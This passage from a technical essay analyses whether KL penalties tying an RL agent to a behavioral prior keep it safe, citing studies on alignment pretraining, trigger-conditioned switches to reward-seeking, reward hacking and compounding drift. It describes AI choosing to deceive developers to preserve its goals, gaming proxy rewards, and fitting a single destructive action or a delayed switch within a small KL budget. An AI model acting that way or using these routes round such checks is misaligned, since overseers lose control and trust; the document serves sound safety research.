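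Another reply is that engineers can choose what goes into the prior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other. The researchers then told each model it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios, such as one where it could deceive its developers to preserve its own goals.

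The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The synthetic documents covered scenarios from the first group of questions, which came from articles and similar sources, but none from the second group, which came from textbooks.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
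| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit carried over to scenarios that the documents did not cover. It also persisted after all the models went through the same instruction and safety training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Average performance on standard tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points.

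In the clerk's case, curation of this kind would change how much reward advantage each act needs over silence. Suppose new training examples raise the prior probability of telling the customer from 1% to 30% and lower silence to 69%. Telling the customer then needs an advantage of only 0.8β, while altering the records needs 4.2β. A curated prior can therefore favor the endorsed act over a bad one that is equally rare in people's behavior, which there was no reason to expect from a prior learned from behavior alone.

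The experiment is limited because its models were small and chose between two written answers instead of acting. A model may learn which answer a good AI would give and still behave differently on a long task. After the later training, the model that had read extra stories of badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is hard to explain simply. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target later.

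Curation also needs someone to decide what good behavior is. In this experiment, the researchers had a language model write the scenarios and both answers, then built the synthetic documents around those answers. The endorsement came from outside the original text, as it would with an evaluator, but earlier. Any mistake in it would become part of the prior, and a KL penalty would then keep the agent close to it.

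Image generators have a milder version of the same problem. Many photographs are blurred, badly lit or poorly framed, so users often wouldn't choose a typical one. Engineers commonly correct this by finishing the training on a smaller set of pictures that people have rated as attractive, or by training the generator to score well on a model that predicts such ratings. The ratings reflect fashions and biases, but a rater can see the whole image before judging it, whereas someone who rates the clerk's silence may never learn that the company overcharged the customer.

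## Why a small KL divergence allows a few decisive deviations

A prior full of decent behavior restrains an agent only to the extent that something keeps the agent close to it. Suppose an agent's KL divergence from its base policy averages less than a thousandth of a nat per token. Even this small an average may not restrain the agent much, because it weights every token equally, while some of the agent's choices matter far more than others.

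### Adding up an episode's divergence

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the world's responses. The world responds in the same way whichever policy is acting, so its factors cancel when we divide the agent's probability by the base policy's. The logarithm turns what remains into a sum with one term per action. Averaging over what the agent does gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

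KL(whole episode) = E[ KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T ]

Here KL_t is the divergence between the agent's and the base policy's distributions at step t, given everything that has happened so far. For a language model, each step is a token.

Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens and follows its base policy at all but one of them. At that one, which might approve a payment or confirm that a backup should be deleted, it always picks an option that the base policy picks once in 1,000 times. The total KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which averages 0.0007 nats per token. A second agent has the same total but diverges by 0.0007 nats at every token. Where the base policy is evenly split between two options, this shifts the odds to about 52 to 48, so the second agent's text would be hard to tell from the base policy's at any particular point.

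The rest of an unusual plan can add little KL divergence once the agent has started it. After the opening line of a resignation letter, for example, the base policy assigns high probability to continuing the letter. The malicious adviser in the previous section works the same way, and its divergence is at most 4.6 nats however long the conversation lasts. A KL limit does restrict how many separate unlikely choices an agent can force. With a limit of 20 nats, it can force two choices that each have a base probability of one in 1,000, but not a third. A dangerous plan that needs ten such choices, each still that unlikely after the earlier ones, would require 69 nats.

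### How likely a rare outcome can become

An agent does not have to make a rare outcome certain. Let ε be the outcome's probability under the base policy over the whole episode, and let p be its probability under the agent. The cheapest way to get from ε to p is to keep the base policy's proportions among the trajectories that lead to the outcome, and likewise among those that don't. The divergence is then

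p·log(p/ε) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

The table shows the highest probability that each total budget allows.

| Base probability | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 5 nats | Cost of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 80% | 6.9 nats |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41% | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 27% | 20.7 nats |

If the KL divergence over an entire episode is limited to 1 nat, an outcome with a one-in-a-million probability under the prior can happen almost one time in ten. If the outcome is a thousand times rarer under the prior, this maximum falls only to 5.9%, because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the prior probability. An outcome with a prior probability of about one in 10⁴³ could still reach 1%.

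Policies with the same divergence can also carry very different risks. Best-of-n sampling with 1,400 answers has a divergence of about 6.25 nats. It can only return one of the 1,400 answers it sampled, so a one-in-a-million answer comes out at most 0.14% of the time, even if the evaluator gives it the highest score. Another policy with the same divergence could give that answer half the time. Best-of-n sampling, like a quantilizer, caps the factor by which any answer's probability can increase. A KL budget imposes no such cap, so an engineer can't tell from the divergence alone which of these two policies training has produced.

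### One pixel and one action

The same arithmetic applies to whole pictures. A guided generator with a divergence of 1 nat from the unguided model could produce, 9.5% of the time, a picture that the unguided model produces once in a million samples. Guided image generation and value optimization differ in the effect that a small part of a sample can have.

A 64-by-64 picture of a goldfinch has 4,096 pixels. If one turns bright green, the picture still shows a goldfinch, and most viewers would not notice the change. Turning the goldfinch into a robin takes coordinated changes to many pixels. However, a few pixels can change a digit on a price tag, and an early denoising step can affect the composition of the whole picture. Even then, a person can look at the finished picture before using it.

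In a trajectory, later steps depend on earlier ones. If an agent deletes a database at step 50, the database is missing for all the remaining steps, and 9,999 ordinary actions do not make up for the loss. A measure that adds up small departures, as KL divergence does, therefore suits image generation better than planning.

### Where training changes a language model

In practice, training does concentrate its changes at a few token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. One version used DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other used SimpleRL, which restricts the changes more tightly. The team compared each trained model's next-token distribution with the base model's at every position in solutions the trained model had written. They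 used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds log 2, so the results don't convert directly into a KL budget.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions with SimpleRL and more than 83% with DAPO. On average, it was highest near the start of an answer, where a model chooses its approach. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions.

To test how much the few changed positions mattered, the team let one model write and the other choose the next token wherever the two differed strongly. The table shows the results on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

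| Writer | Source of the swapped tokens | Swapped tokens per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL model | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL model | Base model | 29 (5%) | 26% | about 8% |
| Base model | DAPO model | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO model | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | about 8% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was thus enough to give the base model all the gains of SimpleRL training, or to remove them from the trained model. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable to a human reader but still led the solution astray. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the effect was spread over many tokens and didn't depend on any single one. The experiment supports the claim that the average divergence can be low even when important changes occur, but it is not an example of one disastrous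 action, since many tokens contributed and the changes made by training were improvements.

Another finding in *Sparse but Critical* supports the analogy. Where the trained model differed strongly from the base model, its top-ranked option was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL. Training mostly reordered options that were already plausible under the base model, and seldom promoted one that was nearly impossible.

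How often reinforcement learning turns a very unlikely token into the first choice depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes RLRT, a method meant to encourage exploration in reasoning. At positions where the model's predictions changed a lot, RLRT made tokens with a base probability below one in 1,000 the first choice more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. Only about half of its top 20 candidates were also in the base model's top 20. These results don't show how an agent with access to a bank account would behave, but they suggest that engineers cannot count on reinforcement learning to leave the probabilities of rare tokens low.

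### A base policy that cannot rule things out

So far we have taken the base probabilities as given. In practice they come from a model that imitates people, and that model may assign some probability to things people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, examine how a capable agent could exploit these errors.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances guarantees that two points close to a third are fairly close to each other. If trusted people never take a certain action that the base policy takes 0.5% of the time, their divergence from the base policy can be as small as 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the base policy exactly has zero divergence from it. Yet the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do.

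Training an imitator makes KL(people‖base) small, where "base" is the imitator's distribution. This divergence grows quickly if the imitator misses something people do, but hardly at all if it gives a little probability to things people don't do. In an image generator, similar excess probability produces some broken pictures, but a reinforcement learning agent can search the extra actions for whatever earns reward.

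The paper's main theorem concerns an idealized imitator, called a Solomonoff inductor, that is trained on trusted people's actions for a while and then predicts what they would do next. It uses a weighted mixture of all computer programs that could predict those actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and loses weight when it predicts badly.

For any event that has not appeared in the data so far, such as the arrival of the year 2050, every program in the mixture has a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens. After that, the variant searches for actions that get nearly the highest possible reward and predicts those actions. It needs Δ bits of extra code to recognize the event, compute the reward, set the threshold for a good enough result and run the search.

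The variant's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Since the event has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, and no amount of data has changed the ratio of their weights. When the event arrives, the variants together hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The base policy must therefore give at least that much probability to a switch to reward-seeking. For an agent that makes the switch,

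KL(agent‖base) ≤ Δ·log 2 ≈ 0.69·Δ nats

for the whole rest of its life. (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead, which gives a looser bound that is also true.) If the extra code takes 100 bits, the switch costs at most 69 nats. That would be a very generous budget for one conversation, but an agent that takes a million actions would average only 0.00007 nats per action.

The bound does not depend on how the people behaved or how long the imitator observed them. More data helps only because it already includes some of the simple events, and new ones keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. For example, a date in the far future can have a very short description. The agent can also wait for such an event without using any of its KL budget because, by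 the chain rule, copying the base policy until then adds no divergence.

The theorem shows that a reward-seeking policy fits within a modest KL budget, but not that training would find it. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires something bad, such as seizing control of the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues concede that no computer can run the imitator, but they regard it as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction, and take its failure as a warning about systems that approach that ideal. But real networks may generalize more confidently from "people never do this" than the ideal imitator does, which experiments would need to test.

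### The silent teacher

In the experiment, a language model played a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an openly available model from Mistral AI, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base policy. After each of the student's replies, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

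The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat but could not make it work. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They then designed a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget for the episode, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the rating model scored as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the episode. It used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to more empty messages, so continuing them added very little KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher could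 not change the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty, but it used almost all its budget trying to establish the same pattern of empty messages and partly succeeded.

The effect persisted in longer conversations, even though the same KL budget had to cover more tokens. When the researchers doubled the length to 512 tokens, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. A teacher with 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same average per token as one with 10 nats over 256, but it gave empty replies more often. The researchers advise practitioners to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

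GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of pairs and to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%, and it preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%. More optimization made the conversations worse, although the harm was mild, in that a teacher who ignores the student seems condescending.

The agent's silence could reflect something people do or an error in the base model's imitation of them. If a policy always follows a certain pattern and its KL divergence from the base model is 10 nats, the base model must give that pattern a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent diverged more from real human text than from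 the base model. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted real conversations to check it.

The experiment used one base model and seven training runs, one of which the researchers set aside because the agent had learned too little. It confirms that an agent can incur a KL penalty once to reach a simple pattern that the base policy will then continue. As the researchers point out, it doesn't test whether the best strategies for getting reward tend to be simple, since silence was simple for reasons that had little to do with its being optimal.

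### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL budget but changing the base policy to an imitator like the one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the person it is imitating, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator requests an action from the person.

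As long as the correct model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Each ratio between the agent's probability and the base policy's is then at least as large as the ratio between the agent's and the person's. It follows that

KL(agent‖imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖person)

so a budget measured against the imitator is at least as strict when measured against the person. An action that the person would never take has a probability of zero under the imitator, and no finite budget allows it.

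The 2022 paper illustrates the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considers about half a million models of her habits. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and none of the clients left in any of 20 runs. The probability of asking shrinks over time, and the expected sum of its cubes is provably finite. But the proven limit on that sum is extremely loose. It is about 10⁵⁰ for this example if all the models start with equal weight.

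The method also needs the correct model of the person to be among those it considers, which is seldom realistic. Someone has to choose the minimum weight a model needs to be included, and there is no general rule for choosing it. Nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate the method for large language models. A group of separately trained networks might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also expect any such restraint to limit how far an agent can surpass people.

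Even a perfect version would correct only the errors of imitation. If people really do something harmful once in a million times, the agent can do it 9.5% of the time with a KL divergence of 1 nat from human behavior.

### Rewards with and without a ceiling

Whether an agent would use its KL budget on a rare outcome depends on how much reward that outcome brings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into the true value of an output and an error. The error is light-tailed if the probability of large errors under the base policy falls at least as fast as some exponential in their size, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than every exponential.

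With heavy-tailed errors, an agent can raise the average proxy reward as high as it likes while keeping the divergence as close to zero as it likes. It can do this by picking a threshold t and raising the total probability of all outputs with an error above t to c/t, for some constant c. Because each of these errors exceeds t, together they add more than c to the average. With a higher threshold, the agent boosts fewer outputs with larger errors. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, in which an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, with a light tail, in which the probability is e⁻ᵗ.

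| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t after boosting | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In every row, the average error rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and by about 10 with the light one. The KL divergence needed to produce this rise falls toward zero with the heavy tail but stays near 10 nats with the light one.

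The agent's outputs are almost the same as the base policy's. If true value is light-tailed, a divergence near zero leaves average true value no higher than under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means that optimization doesn't raise true value, however high the measured reward. It would be a catastrophe in the usual sense only if the few outputs with enormous errors did serious damage. Kwa and colleagues also prove a similar result for an agent that conditions on a proxy reward above some threshold. Sampling would therefore not solve the problem for a planner that conditions on ever higher scores.

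The same paper also shows that weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. It tests two openly available reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the evidence points to light tails. It also reports a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one found for the larger model was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02.

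These tests could not cover all possible sequences. Light tails alone also do not make a reward model safe, since Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under optimization even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in that case were not independent of true value, because outputs that exploit a reward model may also be worse. They also doubt that training would usually end at the policies in their proof, which are only one family among many with a high reward. They conclude more firmly that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked so far.

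In guided image generation, the reward is log p(y|x), which cannot exceed zero because a probability cannot exceed 1. This limits how much guidance can favor a strange picture. If the classifier gives an ordinary goldfinch picture a probability of 0.9, guidance with a weight of 1 can raise a strange picture's odds relative to it by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. With a weight of 10, the limit is about 2.9. An agent's reward, however, may have no upper limit. If a trick scores 100 points more than honest work, optimizing with a KL penalty of β = 10 multiplies the trick's relative odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If it scores 1,000 points more, the factor is e¹⁰⁰.

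As the earlier example of honest plans and a trick showed, the ceiling helps little on hard tasks, where ordinary samples score far below it. Engineers can also impose a ceiling outside image generation by limiting any reward to a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create a new error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

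### Tighter limits on rare acts

A small enough total KL budget does keep rare outcomes rare, but it also prevents most useful changes. Keeping a one-in-a-million outcome below one in 1,000 requires a budget of about 0.006 nats for the whole episode. With that budget, an agent that succeeds at a task half the time could raise its success rate only to about 55%. Always succeeding would take 0.69 nats.

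Another reply is to use a different measure, but not every alternative is an improvement. Total variation distance, for example, measures how much probability an agent has moved from some outcomes to others. With a limit of 1%, the agent could, 1% of the time, take an action that its base policy never takes. A limit on KL divergence at least rules this out.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, recommend the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average ratio

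C = Σ π(x)·( π(x) / base(x) )

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of a million counts only twice as much as a ratio of 1,000. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. For the earlier agent, which succeeds half the time and should learn to succeed always, the closest policy that does so has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and an average ratio of C = 2. Either limit allows the same improvement on the task, but a KL limit of 0.69 nats would let a one-in-a-million outcome reach 6.8%, while a limit of C = 2 would hold it to 0.1%.

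In their method, Huang and colleagues add the chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. At the optimum, the reward then satisfies

r(x) = β·( ratio + log ratio ) + constant

whereas with KL alone only the logarithm appears. To become 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy, an option needs a reward about 1,006β higher than that of an option whose probability stays the same. With KL alone, 6.9β is enough. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the combined penalty limits every ratio to roughly 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor, and the KL penalty only to exp(R/β). For R = 10β, these come to 11 and about 22,000.

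In the three-option example from the first section, the rare option had a base probability of one in 10,000 and a reward of 5. The KL penalty at β = 0.5 raised its probability to 57%, while the combined penalty at the same β keeps it below 0.1%. This prevents nearly all the damage if the reward of 5 is false, but it lowers the average reward from about 3.06 to 0.21 if the reward is real.

The chi-squared divergence also has a statistical justification. A reward model learns from comparisons between the base policy's outputs, so its training data includes few examples of outputs the base policy rarely produces. The divergence measures how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method does nearly as well as any policy whose outputs the data cover adequately. The proof assumes that the model can represent the best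 policy and that people's choices follow a standard formula based on the true reward. The guarantee therefore covers errors from having too few comparisons, but not errors from raters who consistently prefer flattery.

Allowing ordinary improvements can also weaken this protection, because average ratios multiply across independent tasks. An agent that goes from even odds to certain success on each of ten such tasks in one episode has an average ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A limit loose enough to allow that would also let the agent raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to about 3%. The corresponding KL budget of 6.9 nats would let the agent raise it to 55%.

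## How small deviations compound over long tasks

An agent can also depart from its behavioral prior through many deviations, each too small to notice. Defenders of the analogy are more confident than its critics that such deviations stay harmless over a long task.

Like an agent, an image sampler works in steps and feeds its own output back into the network. But engineers train the network on every noise level the sampler passes through, and each run is short. The next image starts from fresh noise, so an error in one image cannot affect the next. An agent may work for thousands of steps without a fresh start, and its early actions determine which situations it meets later.

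### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

An imitation learner copies an expert's recorded actions, much as a behavioral prior copies people's. The imitator's actions influence what it sees next, so an error can lead it into situations the expert never got into and the recordings don't cover, where it may make more errors. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

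Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the imitator makes a mistake with average probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. Then

cost(imitator) ≤ cost(expert) + T²·ε

The imitator can make its first mistake at any of T steps. After that, it may be in a situation that no recording covers and incur the maximum loss at every remaining step. Its expected total loss can therefore grow with the square of T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some tasks do show this quadratic growth, so no one can improve on it without further assumptions.

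They also quote a formula by Kääriäinen for predicting sequences. One task that fits it is to keep repeating whichever of two symbols came last. During training, the imitator always sees the correct last symbol. In use it sees its own last output, so after one slip it repeats the wrong symbol until a second slip happens to correct it. The expected number of wrong symbols is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

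The table uses ε = 0.001.

| Length of sequence | Wrong symbols if each slip spoiled only one | Wrong symbols expected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 |

When the sequence lengthens from 10 to 100 symbols, the number of errors grows about 86-fold, close to the 100-fold increase that quadratic growth would give. The increase then slows because the share of wrong symbols levels off at half.

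Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger. The imitator acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the imitator reached, and the imitator retrains on all the answers collected so far. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. A policy with error rate ε in the situations it reaches has an extra cost of at most u·T·ε. For T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, this bound is 5, while the quadratic bound is 1,000, the highest cost possible. But the improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one early mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

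A language model is trained on human text, which mostly describes situations that people get into. An agent that works alone for weeks may reach other situations, where the model's predictions are less reliable and no expert has supplied the right answers. A KL penalty does not detect this, because an agent that copies its base policy exactly has zero divergence in every situation.

### When longer tasks do not hurt imitation

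Later theory is more favorable to the defenders. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that plain imitation can avoid quadratic growth under certain conditions. The imitator has to train by maximizing the probability it gives to the expert's actions, as language models do. The expert's policy has to be one of the N policies that the imitator can represent, and N must not grow with the length of the task, which usually means using the same parameters at every step. The total reward for the task has to lie between 0 and some limit R.

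If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then after n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss compared with the expert ≤ 8·R·log(2N/δ) / n

The bound on the imitator's loss depends on the number of steps only through R, the maximum total reward. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the imitator loses at most 1.4% of R on a task of any length. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the number of steps, so the loss can grow linearly with task length but not quadratically.

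The proof bounds the loss over whole runs instead of single steps. Let D be the probability that the imitator's choice differs from the expert's at least once during a run. Runs without a difference lose nothing, and a run with one loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most R·D. The imitator and the expert pass through the same situations until they first differ, so D is the same whether it is measured on the expert's runs or the imitator's. Entering unfamiliar situations therefore adds no further factor of T.

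The quadratic bound is still correct. It starts from an error rate per step, and if that rate stays fixed, the chance of an error somewhere in the run can grow with the run's length. Under the conditions that Foster and colleagues set, that chance stays below a fixed limit.

People do not always act the same way in the same situation, and the guarantee is weaker for experts who vary. When rewards come at every step, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total loss below a fixed amount may grow with the square of the task's length. However, the loss need not grow as a share of the maximum reward. The problem is also smaller if the expert's variations make little difference to the outcome.

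Foster and colleagues trained imitators on tasks of different lengths and adjusted the rewards so that results were comparable. For Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the loss did not depend on task length. For the Atari game BeamRider, it fell slightly on longer tasks. Imitators of generated text also did about equally well at different lengths, though those results were less clear-cut.

Walker2d is an encouraging case because its actions are continuous, and the proof above handles continuous actions poorly. If the expert turns a wheel by exactly 12.3 degrees, an imitator will almost never match that angle exactly, so D is close to 1 and the bound is useless. How far the imitator drifts depends instead on whether the system amplifies small errors. Suppose a robot strays by another millimeter at every step. If its motion also shrinks any existing error by 10% per step, it never strays more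 than 10 millimeters, but if its motion enlarges the error by 10% per step, it is about 1.2 meters off after 50 steps and 138 meters off after 100. Walker2d shows that an imitator can avoid such growth on at least one task that requires balance.

For a behavioral prior, the most doubtful condition is that the network can represent the expert's policy. People act on memories and observations that are missing from the recordings, so a model may be unable to match their behavior however much data it is trained on. Foster and colleagues expect instabilities in practice and describe existing theory as too coarse to explain them.

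### A thousand small shifts in one direction

An agent trained for reward deviates from its prior because doing so increases its reward, so its deviations tend to point in the same direction, unlike an imitator's accidental errors.

Suppose the people who run a shop order 100 units of stock a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and each day's order is independent of the others. The shop sells exactly 100 units a day. An agent whose proxy reward slightly favors full shelves orders 101 units on average, with the same spread. The divergence between two bell curves of equal width is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. The agent has moved by 0.1 standard deviations, so each order costs

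0.1² / 2 = 0.005 nats

After 1,000 days, the total is 5 nats, and the agent has ordered 1,000 units too many. The standard deviation of people's total order over that time is 10·√1,000, or about 316 units, so the agent's total is 3.2 standard deviations above their average.

| Days | Total divergence | Excess stock | Shift in standard deviations of the total | Chance that people's total is at least as high |
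|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 nats | 10 | 0.32 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.5 nats | 100 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 5 nats | 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 50 nats | 10,000 | 10 | about 1 in 10²³ |

No single order would look unusual to an auditor. An imitator with errors of the same size in random directions would have the same divergence, but most of its errors would cancel. After 1,000 days, its total would typically be off by about 32 units instead of 1,000. So good results on imitation don't show whether small deviations will add up in agents trained on a reward.

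A similar shift in a picture is harmless. Raising each of the 12,288 numbers in a small image of a goldfinch by 0.1 standard deviations would make the picture only slightly brighter. If the numbers varied independently, the divergence would be 61 nats, more than the shop agent accumulates in 10,000 days.

A KL penalty does not stop the drift. Suppose the proxy pays an amount a for each standard deviation by which the agent raises an order. The agent then chooses the shift m that maximizes

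a·m − β·m²/2

The best choice is m = a/β every day, so an agent with a = 0.1β will order 101 units a day for as long as the task lasts. A KL budget for the whole task works better, because under a budget of K nats no policy can move the average total order by more than √(2K) of its standard deviations. A budget of 0.5 nats limits the shift to one standard deviation, whether the task takes ten days or 10,000.

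In a real shop, people would notice the stock piling up. Suppose they reduce each order by 10% of any excess, and the agent does the same but still adds its one unit. The excess then settles at around 10 units, or only 0.44 standard deviations of the shop's usual stock level, although the divergence is still 5 nats per 1,000 days. The amount of drift therefore depends on whether the base policy or the world corrects it. The defenders' confidence is reasonable for tasks where this happens, but less reasonable where the drift is hard to see or people have no habit of correcting it.

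### Comparing where policies end up

The two shops have the same total divergence but very different amounts of stock. To tell them apart, one can compare the situations that a policy reaches as well as its actions. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each combination of situation and action over a run, usually with less weight on later steps. A policy's average reward depends only on this measure:

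average reward = Σ occupancy(s, a)·reward(s, a)

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use occupancy measures to define reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high proxy reward in a way its designers did not want. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the situations a base policy encounters and the actions it takes. Without this requirement, even the exact opposite of the true reward would count as a proxy. Reward hacking occurs only when an agent optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

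One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true aim is short travel times. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But an agent trained on average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation in their behavior is little evidence of how average speed relates to travel time when the ramps are blocked.

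The main theorem limits the damage. Let k be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/k)·( proxy gain − √((1 − k²)·χ²) )

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. It is one less than the average ratio from the previous section, computed with occupancies instead of action probabilities.

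To prove this, take the standardized proxy and subtract k times the standardized true reward. Under the base policy, what is left has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − k². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of occupancy can move the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². It follows that

proxy gain − k·(true gain) ≤ √((1 − k²)·χ²)

and rearranging gives the theorem.

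With k = 0.8, an agent that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at χ² = 1.44 must raise the true reward by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Designers can avoid reward hacking by accepting only policies with a bound above zero, but Laidlaw and colleagues show that sometimes no policy meets this condition, even though some policy would raise the true reward. Designers also need a good estimate of k, which requires some knowledge of the true reward.

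### Small averages over many steps

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on actions alone cannot offer this guarantee. The result covers KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and a broad family of similar measures. In some task, a policy can improve the penalized objective while earning less true reward than the base policy, and such a task exists however steeply the penalty rises with the average divergence per step.

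The proof uses a good state that the base policy has a tiny chance of leaving at each step. Once it leaves, it can never return. The proxy is wrong about this part of the task and scores leaving above staying. A second policy is twice as likely to leave at each step.

Suppose an agent's chance of leaving a good situation rises from 0.1% to 0.2% per step. While the agent remains in that situation, the divergence from the behavioral prior is only about 0.0004 nats per step, but over 1,000 steps the probability of having left rises from 63% to 86%. If the task were ten times as long and both chances were ten times as small, these probabilities would be practically the same, with a tenth of the divergence per step. A long enough task can therefore allow a large change in the outcome under any fixed, nonzero limit on the average divergence per step.

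This is consistent with the earlier finding that a total KL budget limits how likely an outcome can become. The theorem concerns the average KL per step, which does not bound drift. In this example, the average shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer, while the total stays at about 0.17 nats. A total of K nats cannot change the probability of any event by more than √(K/2), which is 29 percentage points here. The actual change is 23 points.

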